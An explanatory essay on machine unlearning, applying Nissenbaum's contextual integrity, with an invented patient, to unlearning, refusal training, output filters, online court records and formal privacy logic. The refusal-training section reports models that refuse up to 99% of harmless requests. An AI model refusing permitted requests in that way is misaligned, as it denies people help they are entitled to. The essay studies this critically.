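# Specifying unlearning targets when harm depends on context, not content

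## Contextual integrity and three ways to stop a model passing on a fact

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Privacy law prompted much of the early research, and the same methods now come up in debates over copyright and weapons knowledge. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on who passes personal information to whom, about whom, and on what terms. This theory fits awkwardly with unlearning because an unlearning request specifies information to remove, while contextual integrity is about how information is shared, and the same information can be shared in both good and bad ways.

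Ruth Calder, an invented patient, tells her neurologist that she has epilepsy, and this doesn't violate her privacy. Her clinic then passes the diagnosis to her employer without her knowledge and sells it to an advertiser promoting a drug. Most people would say the clinic wronged her both times, even though the neurologist, the employer and the advertiser all received the same information.

### Nissenbaum's four theses

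In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed contextual integrity as a benchmark for judging public surveillance, which older theories of privacy handled badly. The idea draws on Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the view that different areas of social life have their own rules about who should get what. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) set out the theory as four theses, each building on the one before.

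Thesis 1 is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. "Flow" means the passing of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum chose this neutral word over "share", "collect" and "disseminate" because each of those carries assumptions. The thesis rejects the familiar idea of trading privacy for security or convenience, which only makes sense if privacy means stopping the flow of information. Nothing in the thesis favours stopping it. For example, when Calder's neurologist sends her scans to a surgeon, Calder gives up no privacy in return for care.

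Under Thesis 2, a flow is appropriate when it follows, or at least does not break, the informational norms of its social context, which Nissenbaum also calls privacy norms. Contexts are spheres of life such as health care or education, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Their norms may be written law or unspoken habit, and they vary between cultures and periods. For example, colleagues do not ask one another about salaries, but a landlord expects a tenant to disclose finances. Contextual integrity therefore differs from the "notice and choice" approach used on websites, under which a company has respected privacy once it has told people what it will do and let them refuse, whatever the practice is.

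Thesis 3 is that a full description of a flow has five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal duty. Calder's three flows look like this:

| | To the neurologist | To the employer | To the advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Calder | The clinic | The clinic |
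| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer | A marketing firm |
| Subject | Calder | Calder | Calder |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without her knowledge | Sale |

Subject and information type are constant across the table. Everything that separates the acceptable flow from the other two sits in the remaining rows.

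Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified because disputes often depend on one that people have overlooked. A street camera, for example, changes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because people on the street can see a passer-by who sees them but cannot see whoever watches the footage. The camera's defenders overlook this when they say that any passer-by could see the same scene. Two large survey experiments that Nissenbaum ran with Kirsten Martin support the scheme. Respondents' privacy expectations were sensitive to all five parameters, and incomplete descriptions left room for different interpretations. Nissenbaum does allow a parameter to go unstated when the setting makes its value clear. It is usually safe to assume that the subject in a hospital's access system is a patient, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such setting from which to infer missing values.

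Thesis 4 concerns how to evaluate the norms themselves. A breach of an established norm counts as a violation on its face, but an evaluator still compares the old practice with the new one, since otherwise the theory would condemn every useful novelty. The comparison considers the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the functions, purposes and values of the context.

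Most of what is distinctive about contextual integrity comes from that last layer. If only interests counted, Calder's wish for discretion would have to be weighed against an employer's wish for healthy staff and a drug company's wish for customers, and it is not obvious which would win. Nissenbaum answers that patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors, switch between them or stay away, which endangers them and other people and defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning may support passing on a diagnosis to public health officials over the patient's objection, if that helps to contain a contagious disease.

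The theory starts with a presumption in favour of entrenched norms, but norms often become entrenched because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum more or less grants this objection. She hopes, but does not argue, that careful evaluation will expose bad conventions as well as good ones. Still, the presumption is rebuttable, so a critic can use Thesis 4 against a norm as easily as a defender can use it for one.

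### A sixth parameter

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on turning the theory into formal logic, thinks use should be added to its five parameters. Suppose Calder tells her employer about the epilepsy because she needs to come off night shifts. That flow is fine. A year later, a manager remembers the epilepsy and passes her over for promotion because of it. The information has not reached anyone new, so it is hard to explain what went wrong in terms of flows alone.

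Datta argues that American privacy rules, including those for health and financial data, often mention use. Nissenbaum says she is "increasingly persuaded" for a different reason, company takeovers. Two firms may face strict conditions on passing data to each other, or an outright ban, but if one buys the other, it gets the data anyway.

A transmission principle can sometimes include a limit on use ("for treatment only"), but a condition on sharing information differs from a limit on what the recipient does with it afterwards. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to AI assistants that remember earlier conversations, makes the related point that the legal concept of "purpose" does not map perfectly onto Nissenbaum's parameters. It also describes a problem it calls contextual migration, where a user mentions a health problem while seeking health advice and the assistant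 later brings it into a conversation with different norms.

Researchers who apply the theory to language models often leave out most of it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine such works and judged that only one kept to the idea of privacy as appropriate flow. The other eight measured something else under the same name, such as leakage of "sensitive" data or compliance with a statute. Neither is the same as a breach of a privacy norm. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The same problem arises with requests for forgetting, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not discuss. "Forget Ruth Calder's diagnosis" specifies a subject and an information type but leaves out the theory's other three parameters.

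### How a model comes to hold the diagnosis

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that during training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and the process adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions improve. OpenAI says it leaves out sites that aggregate personal information and filters the rest, but acknowledges that its training data may still incidentally include personal information.

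Suppose a charity's fundraising page says that Ruth Calder has epilepsy. Each time a model trains on that sentence, "epilepsy" becomes a little more probable after her name, but one pass usually has little lasting effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to a model's training text and tracked their probabilities. The probabilities rose through many tiny updates and fell again unless the text repeated the facts. The paper also describes a study in which models could answer questions about a fact after further training only if the original text had stated it in several different ways.

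A model can reproduce some training text exactly, even though it has no file inside it with Calder's page. OpenAI states in its article only that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents and gave Pythia-6.9b the words before each one. It completed 13.6% of them perfectly, about 66 items. The smallest model in the same family completed 2.7%, and models trained for longer also parroted more.

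A model that cannot recite the charity page might still answer "Does Ruth Calder have a neurological condition?" correctly, so the exact string is not really the problem for Calder. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model can use what it has learned in new sentences and new tasks, and finds that the two may arise under different conditions. Larger models are better at factual recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on simple facts such as capitals and official languages, and within the Pythia family accuracy rose from 13% for a model with 160 million parameters to 53% for one with 12 billion. Some facts were missing from the small models, which named none of the book authors they were asked for.

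So when a model does not produce the diagnosis, it is hard to tell why. The model may never have absorbed it, or the question may have been the wrong one. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) calls information "hidden" when direct questions seldom recover it, and stresses that this describes only the model's behaviour. The label does not imply that the information has gone or that it survives intact.

A developer who wants to stop a model from revealing Calder's diagnosis can try to undo the diagnosis's effect on the model's parameters, train the model to decline requests for it, or check the model's output before anyone sees it.

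### Unlearning: matching a model that never saw the data

The standard definition of unlearning compares the altered model with a hypothetical one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give it in the following form. Let $D$ be the training dataset and $F$ the forget set, the part of $D$ whose influence has to go. The rest, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. $\mathsf{Train}$ is the training procedure, and it involves chance: the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. $\Theta_R$ is the random model that comes out of training on $R$ alone. $\Theta'$ is the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model and $F$. Finally, $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ is the probability distribution of a random model, meaning how likely each possible setting of the weights is. Unlearning is *exact*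 if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it,

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R), \qquad \Theta_R \sim \mathsf{Train}(R).$$

The equation sets two distributions equal because there is no single correct retrained model to match. The idea goes back to Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015.

One way to satisfy the equation is to discard the model and train a new one on $R$. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that the field calls this the "gold standard" and that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Some procedures keep the full guarantee by organising the original training so that a deletion requires rerunning only part of it, but they only work if the model's developers planned for this before training.

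Most work therefore settles for *approximate* unlearning. In the most popular version, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$
$$\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where the ratio limit alone would fail. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. If retraining produces a model in some set 20% of the time, unlearning must produce a model in that set between about 18% and 22% of the time. When both numbers are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning again. When $\varepsilon = 3$, the permitted ratio is about 20, and the guarantee is very weak. The form of the definition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much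 one person's data can affect a result. Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of distance, including ones that compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights, provided that the comparison is always with a model retrained without $F$.

A model can pass this test perfectly and still state Calder's diagnosis. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain why with a measure of memorisation from earlier work. For a training example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the score is

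$$\Pr[f(x) = y \text{ after training with the example}] - \Pr[f(x) = y \text{ after training without it}],$$

where $f$ is the trained model. Say the charity page is the example, and the model names epilepsy 90% of the time with the page in its training data and 85% without it, because a local newspaper ran the story too. The page's score is 0.05. Unlearning the page should remove that sliver and leave the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, from which they delete two circles and a star. The retrained model still classifies the deleted circles correctly, since plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong.

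Matching a retrained model also doesn't guarantee privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) attributes this to the definition of unlearning, which constrains what the outputs are but not what they reveal. Someone with access to the model before and after the deletion can ask both versions the same questions about Calder, and an answer that changes points to what she wanted deleted. Deletions can also weaken privacy for people whose data remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a possible defence of the risk to Calder, which is that she may know about it and still want control over her data. That defence doesn't apply to people who never asked for a deletion.

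### Refusal training: teaching a model to decline

Refusal training keeps the original training data and adds more training. In its simplest form, developers collect prompts that the model should not answer, write a refusal for each, and train the model to imitate the refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares this with two variants. One adds a written chain of reasoning before each decision. The other trains the model to prefer the chosen response over the rejected one in pairs of responses to the same prompt. All three change the weights so that a certain kind of question makes a certain kind of reply more likely.

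Training a model to refuse only harmful requests is harder than training it to refuse. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a comparison in which six models were each trained on roughly 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals, separately for five categories of harm. The training included no examples of harmless prompts that should be answered. The models then refused 93–100% of harmful requests, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. A developer who trained a model this way on questions about Calder might well get one that would not discuss epilepsy with anyone.

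In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says the assistant must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online somewhere, and that whether something is private "depends in part on context". For example, if a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the assistant should give the office number. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the assistant should decline, though it may offer to help the user get in touch through official channels if the user explains why they want it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the rule distinguishes types of information and takes account of the subject's public role. The user's purpose can change what other help the assistant offers, but in this example it does not justify giving out the personal number. Elsewhere OpenAI says it fine-tunes its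 models to reject such requests, so refusal is a learned tendency and is not guaranteed.

### Output-level controls: checking the text on its way out

An output-level control sits outside the model. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt $u$ and an output $w$ and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. A policy is a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness and permissiveness are each easy to achieve alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

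In this definition the guard receives the prompt, but the policy is a list of strings. If "Ruth Calder has epilepsy" is in $B$, it is forbidden in replies to both her neurologist and the advertiser. $B$ is therefore a content-only rule, which must fail wherever the norms for two recipients differ. The mathematics also allows a policy defined over richer descriptions of a flow, but the guard would then need the asker's identity, which the prompt may not reveal.

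Deployed filters can check a model's answer before the user sees it or as it streams. The guard around the Polish model family in *PLLuM* (2025) sits between the user and the model, with separate checks for requests and replies. In one mode, it waits for the whole answer and runs every check at once. If a check fails, it can prompt the model for a repaired version and check that, or return a preset message. In the other mode, it holds back text until the end of each sentence, then checks the sentence before releasing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks text in smaller units, using a small classifier that scores an answer as it streams and stops it once the content becomes harmful. Its English version was trained on 584,575 responses, with labels marking where the harm began in the unsafe ones.

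A filter that stops the model from mentioning Calder's name and diagnosis has to recognise them, so somebody may have to keep both on file. Bogen and colleagues point out this tension between keeping information out of answers and not keeping it at all. Developers can also combine controls. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, reporting on the International AI Safety Report, describes developers who train models to refuse and also filter the models' inputs and outputs.

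### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues sort these methods by what they act on. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, regardless of what the parameters contain. Refusal training, which changes the model, and filters, which change the system around it, are both forms of suppression. Most methods called unlearning in generative AI are also suppression, and Bogen and colleagues think they have more in common with alignment, the wider effort to make models behave as intended.

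The paper's case is that people ask one of these to do the work of the other, or ask both to do what neither can. It lists five mismatches:

1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data, so the information may remain in the parameters and affect later answers.
2. Removing training data does not reliably suppress an output, since a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could still generate one that its developers deleted.
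3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs: a retrained model may reveal a person's health status when a prompt supplies details about that person and the training data include similar people.
4. Outputs are not the same thing as their uses, and an innocuous answer can serve a harmful end that no change to the model could anticipate.
5. Both removal and suppression can have unintended effects on information that nobody meant to touch.

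Which of these matters depends on the complaint. If Calder objects that a company trained on her data without consent, removal may be all she is owed, and the model's output about her is a separate matter. The usual example of a law that favors removal is the European right to erasure, which lets people demand deletion of their personal data, although lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models. If she objects that strangers can get her diagnosis out of a chatbot, suppression may help even if removal does not. The fourth mismatch repeats Datta's problem, because Calder's manager misuses the diagnosis after the answer has left the system, when neither removal nor suppression can control it.

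### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) draws a rough distinction between data-level unlearning, which targets the influence of particular training examples, and concept-level unlearning, whose informal aim is "I do not want my model to generate content related to X". Two papers in 2026 argued that the field needed a stricter distinction. They agree that "unlearning" is used for two different problems, but disagree about which one should keep the name.

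Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion, which has a precise forget set and uses a model retrained without that set as the standard. They would call everything else by another name, such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. Their main argument is that the other goals depend on a policy that somebody has to choose. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Somebody must also decide whether forgetting Calder's epilepsy extends to her seizure medication, or to the fact that she stopped driving, because the training data cannot settle this.

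They also worry that loose usage lets researchers claim success too easily. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses to answer those particular problems, it looks as if it has forgotten the solutions, but it may keep all the general skill it gained from them. Under the retraining standard, it should also lose any skill that a model trained without the solutions would lack. Many benchmarks would not detect the remaining skill, because they count a failure to answer as forgetting.

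Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model by arguing that cost does not change what "unlearning" means, and that authors can name the best available substitute. They concede that not answering is often enough where exposure is the only risk, but deny that this is unlearning. Their most interesting concession is to people who would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour". They call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier has its own guarantee and its own test. This concession strengthens their case because it makes the dispute much less about vocabulary than about evidence.

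Triantafillou and colleagues rename the retraining definition "untraining", because it reverses the effect of training on specific examples. They reserve "unlearning" for something that generalises, as learning does. Let $S$ be a handful of examples of some concept or behaviour, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples of it in the training data. Given $S$, untraining aims to match a model retrained without $S$, while unlearning aims to match one retrained without $S^{\text{full}}$. The two are the same if $S$ includes every example, but otherwise they can differ greatly. If a model has not memorised the examples in $S$, untraining them requires almost no change, while unlearning the concept may require a large one.

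They reject the older data-versus-concept labels as ambiguous. A developer can feed particular data to an algorithm and end up removing a whole concept, or nothing, so it is unclear whether "data unlearning" refers to the input or the result.

Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues disagree about whether concept removal can have a retraining standard at all. Yoon and colleagues treat concept removal as a matter of policy, with no uniquely right answer in the data. Triantafillou and colleagues think it can have a retraining standard wherever a well-defined $S^{\text{full}}$ exists. They exclude diffuse abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a well-defined $S^{\text{full}}$ may not exist for them. They also admit that in practice nobody may be able to list $S^{\text{full}}$, and that a few examples do not determine which concept they represent. For Calder, $S$ might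 be the charity page, and $S^{\text{full}}$ would be every passage that conveys her diagnosis. Deciding whether $S^{\text{full}}$ includes a post about her seizure medication raises the same policy question that Yoon and colleagues raised.

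## Court records on paper and online: when "forget this fact" has a definite meaning

The request "forget Ruth Calder's diagnosis" doesn't specify which passages to delete or who should no longer be able to learn the diagnosis. American courts faced the second question earlier, when they started putting their paper files online.

Suppose Calder sues the employer that passed her over for promotion. The case is about her epilepsy, so it appears in the complaint, the medical evidence and the judgment, all of which are public. *Information Flows in Online Court Records* (Hood and Nissenbaum, 2013) describes a long-standing American presumption that anyone may read court records. But most paper records stayed in "practical obscurity", a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court decision on freedom-of-information requests, because they were hard to search and spread. Calder's neighbour could read about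 her seizures, but first had to know that the case existed, go to the courthouse during opening hours and ask a clerk for the file.

### "Public is public"

Once the file is online, the neighbour needs only Calder's name to find it. Defenders of online access say that nothing important has changed, because the file was always public. NEFAC's *Online Access to State Court Records*, an explainer from a New England press-freedom group, reports that journalists and open-government advocates think a public record's location shouldn't matter. The Boston Bar Association's *Public Access to Electronic Judicial Records* argues that the public has a constitutional and common-law right to electronic court records and to alphabetical indices of criminal cases. The neighbour had no such index when the file was only on paper.

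Nissenbaum replies that one should compare the five parameters before and after the move, and cites a 2012 article on online court records by Amanda Conley and colleagues. For Calder's file, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Paper file in the courthouse | The same file online |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A clerk | The court's website, then any site that copies it |
| Recipient | Someone with reason enough to make the trip | Anyone, including data brokers |
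| Subject | Calder | Calder |
| Information type | Her diagnosis, as part of a lawsuit | The same |
| Transmission principle | On request, in person | On demand, anonymously, in any quantity |

"Public is public" is correct about the subject and the information type. It overlooks the other three rows.

The issue in the last row caused a dispute in Maryland. In June 2005 the Maryland Court of Appeals ordered that information long available on paper at courthouses also be made available electronically. According to *Electronic Access to Court Records* (2007), prosecutors and victims' advocates protested that this would make it easier to intimidate victims and witnesses. Patricia Jessamy, the State's Attorney for Baltimore, stressed the difference between looking up a record unseen and having to face somebody at a courthouse to get it.

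Bailey and Burkell, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, also think that online access removes two protections, the inconvenience of getting a paper file and the accountability that comes with asking for it. They want courts to restore some friction for personal information about parties and witnesses, because they think exposing it does little for transparency or access to justice. Friction is unusual among privacy rules because a clerk can apply it without knowing who is asking. A reporter and a nosy neighbour must both go to the courthouse, but the trip is more likely to deter the neighbour.

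In the end, Maryland still made people go to considerable effort to get some court records. Government Technology, a magazine about technology in the public sector, gave the example of the case against the officers charged over the death of Freddie Gray after his arrest in 2015. Someone looking up the case online could see the parties' names, the types of charges and whether the case was open, but had to visit the courthouse or file a public records request to see the charging documents.

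Unlimited access can also discourage the activity that the records document. The University of Washington's *How public should public records be* (2012) describes research which found that putting public records online, such as those of campaign contributions and property sales, may make some people less willing to take part in public activities. Such effects matter a lot in Nissenbaum's theory. If Calder drops her lawsuit because strangers will read about her seizures, a policy meant to serve open justice will have kept her case out of court.

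The best argument against judging access by context is that it gives officials power over who sees a record. *Electronic Court Record Access* (2014) presents neutrality as a deliberate principle of American freedom-of-information policy since the civil rights era, and contextual privacy as a threat to it. Under a neutral policy, officials do not consider who is asking for a record or why. A clerk who may weigh people's reasons can turn away a hostile reporter as easily as a stalker. Neutrality is thus a content-only rule that people chose because they did not trust officials to judge the context.

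In *Court Data* (2019), the Conference of State Court Administrators (COSCA) takes a middle position. It accepts that court records are public with limited exceptions, but says that courts releasing data need to consider individual privacy, cost, data integrity and the limits of technology.

### What people think of public records

Martin and Nissenbaum's *Privacy of Public Data* tests whether ordinary people share Nissenbaum's view of public records. The paper challenges the practice of giving strong protection to "private" information and little to "public" information. It uses a factorial vignette survey, in which respondents rate short scenarios whose details the researchers vary independently, so that they can estimate how much each detail matters by itself. For example, an employer might learn an applicant's marital status from a data broker, from an online government record, or by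 asking the applicant directly, which served as the baseline.

Respondents were highly sensitive to contextual details such as how information was obtained, so "public is public" does not describe their expectations. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), a critique by the American law professor Diamantis, quotes two further findings. Respondents under 35 were more critical of getting data from brokers and online government records than of asking the person. Women objected more than men to the use of marital status in job applications.

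The survey collected judgments about imagined cases, and Martin and Nissenbaum treat popular opinion as only one determinant of what privacy people can legitimately expect. But it does weaken the claim that people stop caring about a fact once it is on a public record. Diamantis makes use of the fact that the survey does not produce a single norm for everyone.

### Norms as formulas

A computer can apply a privacy norm only if somebody writes it down precisely. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, put part of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later.

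Their model, which Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, outlines, consists of agents who hold roles and send one another messages. A knowledge state $\kappa$ lists who knows what about whom, in triples such as (neurologist, Calder, diagnosis). When agent $q$ receives a message $m$, its contents join what $q$ knows:

$$\kappa' = \kappa \cup \big(\{q\} \times \mathrm{content}(m)\big).$$

A trace is a history of knowledge states, roles and actions. A privacy policy is a formula that is true of acceptable traces and false of the rest.

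Norms in this model are either positive, saying when information may flow, or negative, setting conditions without which it may not. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (2011), a summary of the work that followed, take examples of both from HIPAA, the American health privacy law:

- Positive: a health care provider may disclose health information for treatment.
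- Negative: a provider may disclose psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorised it, with a few exceptions, such as use by the therapist who wrote them.

A message is acceptable if at least one of the positive norms that apply to it holds and all of the negative ones do. In simplified form, with $\varphi^+$ for positive norms and $\varphi^-$ for negative ones, every message must satisfy

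$$(\varphi^+_1 \lor \dots \lor \varphi^+_m) \land (\varphi^-_1 \land \dots \land \varphi^-_n).$$

When Calder's neurologist sends her scans to a surgeon, the treatment clause is enough to permit the disclosure. If the neurologist includes a therapist's notes, the treatment clause still holds, but the disclosure violates the negative norm unless Calder has authorised it or an exception applies.

In this notation, "forget Calder's diagnosis" amounts to a negative norm with a condition that nobody can meet. Since every negative norm must hold, it overrides the treatment clause and every other permission. Deleting (chatbot, Calder, diagnosis) from $\kappa$ would also stop the chatbot from sending the diagnosis. But the message rule above can't delete anything, because a message only adds to what an agent knows.

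Formulas of this kind can cover whole statutes. Datta and colleagues report the first complete formalisations of the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial data. They also found that software cannot enforce such policies just by checking each request on arrival. HIPAA lets a provider tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, and software cannot mechanically test for suspicion. Rules that depend on purpose are difficult for the same reason. Some norms also impose duties to be met later, such as informing a patient in a coma once that becomes practicable.

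The proposed remedy is to audit afterwards. An algorithm called reduce goes through the organisation's log and treats each condition in the policy as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as it can and leaves the rest for a fuller log or a human auditor. In experiments on simulated logs, it handled the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. Auditing afterwards suits a hospital, which employs the people it audits and can discipline them, but the operator of a public chatbot often doesn't know who asked a question or what they did with the answer.

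### What a content-only rule can match

Let $N(r, u, t, p)$ be a norm's verdict, allow or forbid, on a flow to recipient $r$ of information type $t$ about subject $u$ under transmission principle $p$. The sender drops out because it is always the same chatbot. A content-only rule $C(u, t)$ depends only on the subject and the information type. For $C$ to agree with $N$ on every flow,

$$N(r, u, t, p) = N(r', u, t, p') \quad \text{for all } r, r', p, p'.$$

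The proof uses two flows of the same fact about the same person, one that the norm allows and one that it forbids. $C$ treats them alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

Even if a developer deletes every trace of Calder's diagnosis and ends up with exactly the model that retraining without it would have produced, the model will still fail her neurologist, because the error is in the instruction.

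So "forget this fact" fully expresses a privacy norm only when the norm forbids every flow of the fact. Otherwise, someone has to specify which flows it forbids. Calder might mean that employers, advertisers, or anyone who is not treating her should not learn about her epilepsy, and each reading calls for a different control.

Some norms do forbid every flow, or nearly every flow. A chatbot should not give a leaked password to anyone, since its owner should change it and nobody else is entitled to it. Intimate images shared without consent are similar. Police investigating the offence may need to see them, but they would work from the evidence and would not ask a general-purpose model to reproduce it. A content-only rule needs to match the norm only on the flows that the system will actually face, so exceptions that never arise there don't matter.

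Courts redact Social Security numbers from case files, but according to Government Technology, one worry about remote access is that some are missed. Redaction is a content-only rule, since it hides the number from every reader. It works because hardly anyone needs the number to follow the case.

The example also suggests that some content-only rules can work if they divide the information more finely. No single rule suits the whole court file, so Maryland treats party names differently from charging documents, and a court can treat the Social Security number differently from both. Finer division doesn't help with "Ruth Calder has epilepsy", because the same fact is suitable for her neurologist and unsuitable for an advertiser.

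### When forgetting is still the better choice

A rule that doesn't match the norm may still do less harm than a more careful rule that often makes mistakes. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100 requests for a fact from someone's court file. Seventy are appropriate, such as those from lawyers and reporters, and thirty are not. Wrongly refusing an appropriate request does 1 unit of harm, and leaking the fact to someone who should not have it does $k$ units.

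| Policy | Wrong refusals | Leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the fact | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Tell everyone | 0 | 30 | $30k$ |
| Judge by context, right 90% of the time | 7 | 3 | $7 + 3k$ |
| Judge by context, but half the inappropriate requests get through | 7 | 15 | $7 + 15k$ |

Forgetting is better than the 90% control when $70 < 7 + 3k$, which means $k > 21$. Giving up on context therefore makes sense only if a leak is more than 21 times as bad as a wrong refusal. In the last row, half the inappropriate requests succeed because the asker pretends to be a lawyer, and forgetting is better above $k = 4.2$. Telling everyone is the best option only if a leak is much less bad than a wrong refusal, below about $k = 0.26$ in the honest case.

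More generally, let $a$ be the share of requests that are appropriate, $e$ the share of those that the control wrongly refuses, and $\ell$ the share of inappropriate requests that it lets through. Forgetting wins when

$$k > \frac{a(1 - e)}{(1 - a)\,\ell}.$$

The mix of requests therefore matters as much as the seriousness of a leak. If only five requests in a hundred are appropriate and the control is right 90% of the time, forgetting is the better choice when $k$ is above about 0.47, so it is better even if a leak is only half as bad as a wrong refusal. With a leaked password, $a$ is practically zero and forgetting does almost no harm. The value of $k$ also depends on whether the information is available elsewhere. A lawyer whom the chatbot refuses can still go to the courthouse, which makes a wrong refusal less harmful and so raises $k$.

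The table makes forgetting look better than it is, however, because it assumes that forgetting always works. If the fact still comes out one time in ten, whoever asks, the total for forgetting becomes $63 + 3k$. That is worse than the 90% control at any value of $k$, because forgetting then leaks the fact just as often and refuses nine times as many people with a good reason to ask.

Adding up leaks one at a time can also mislead in the other direction. If Calder's neighbour learns of her epilepsy, the harm may go no further than the neighbour. But a single leak of an intimate image is enough to expose it to everybody, because whoever receives it can post it publicly. If thirty inappropriate requests each have an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 96%.

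### Are the norms definite enough to follow?

All of this assumes that we can identify the appropriate requests in order to count them. Several critics deny that contextual integrity lets us do so. The legal scholar Michael Birnhack, whom Diamantis quotes, argued in 2011 that the method looks neutral but requires value judgments at many of its stages. The sociologist James Rule wrote in 2019 that conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion. The privacy section of the social-research textbook *Bit by Bit* adds the practical objection that researchers may not know the norms in advance and find them very hard to measure.

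Diamantis develops the objection by imagining a neutral judge who must use contextual integrity to decide cases between individuals and companies that want their data. The judge must consider values such as freedom, democracy, wealth and efficiency, which have no ranking and no settled meanings. A company that never disclosed a practice has clearly broken the rule under a theory based on consent, but Diamantis suggests that there may be no clear violations under contextual integrity, because some value always supports the other side.

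The judge also has to decide which context the parties are in. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, where reading histories are confidential. Google could answer that its users are customers, or the product it offers advertisers, and the advertisers and the websites in the results might describe the context differently. Diamantis adds that a library asks for a driver's licence before issuing a card, so if Google resembles a library, it might claim the right to identify everyone who runs a search.

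The library argument is weaker than it looks, because a library asks for identification largely to make sure its books are returned, and a search engine lends nothing. Nissenbaum's method allows for this reply, since it tests a norm against the purposes of its context. But Diamantis needs only to show that a well-paid lawyer could seriously make the library argument, and that is hard to dispute.

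Most of Diamantis's case concerns what happens over many lawsuits. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if a judge wrongly permits one, the victims cannot easily bring the question back to court. People gradually get used to the permitted practice until it becomes the norm, and contextual integrity favors existing norms by default. Diamantis calls this a one-way ratchet. Precedent does little to stop it, because a ruling about one context carries little weight in another. Given the age and gender differences in the survey of public records, a ruling about one person might not even settle the matter for someone else in the same context.

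Nissenbaum defends that presumption by arguing that an entrenched norm usually reflects a settled compromise among many interests. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, an evaluator compares a new practice with an established one. But by 2019 she had concluded that an evaluator can skip the comparison and judge a practice's information flows directly. Because this allows an evaluator to reject even flows that everyone has come to accept, the ratchet can in principle be reversed.

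It is less clear that anyone would reverse a gradual change, since Diamantis points out that if a change is slow enough, nobody notices a breach and nobody sues. Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, does not solve this problem, and perhaps no theory of what counts as a violation could. Diamantis is also making a forecast, because most American privacy law still relies on notice and choice, and he concedes that contextual integrity may be the best theory available. Notice and choice is fairly determinate, but by his account it let companies do more or less what they wanted.

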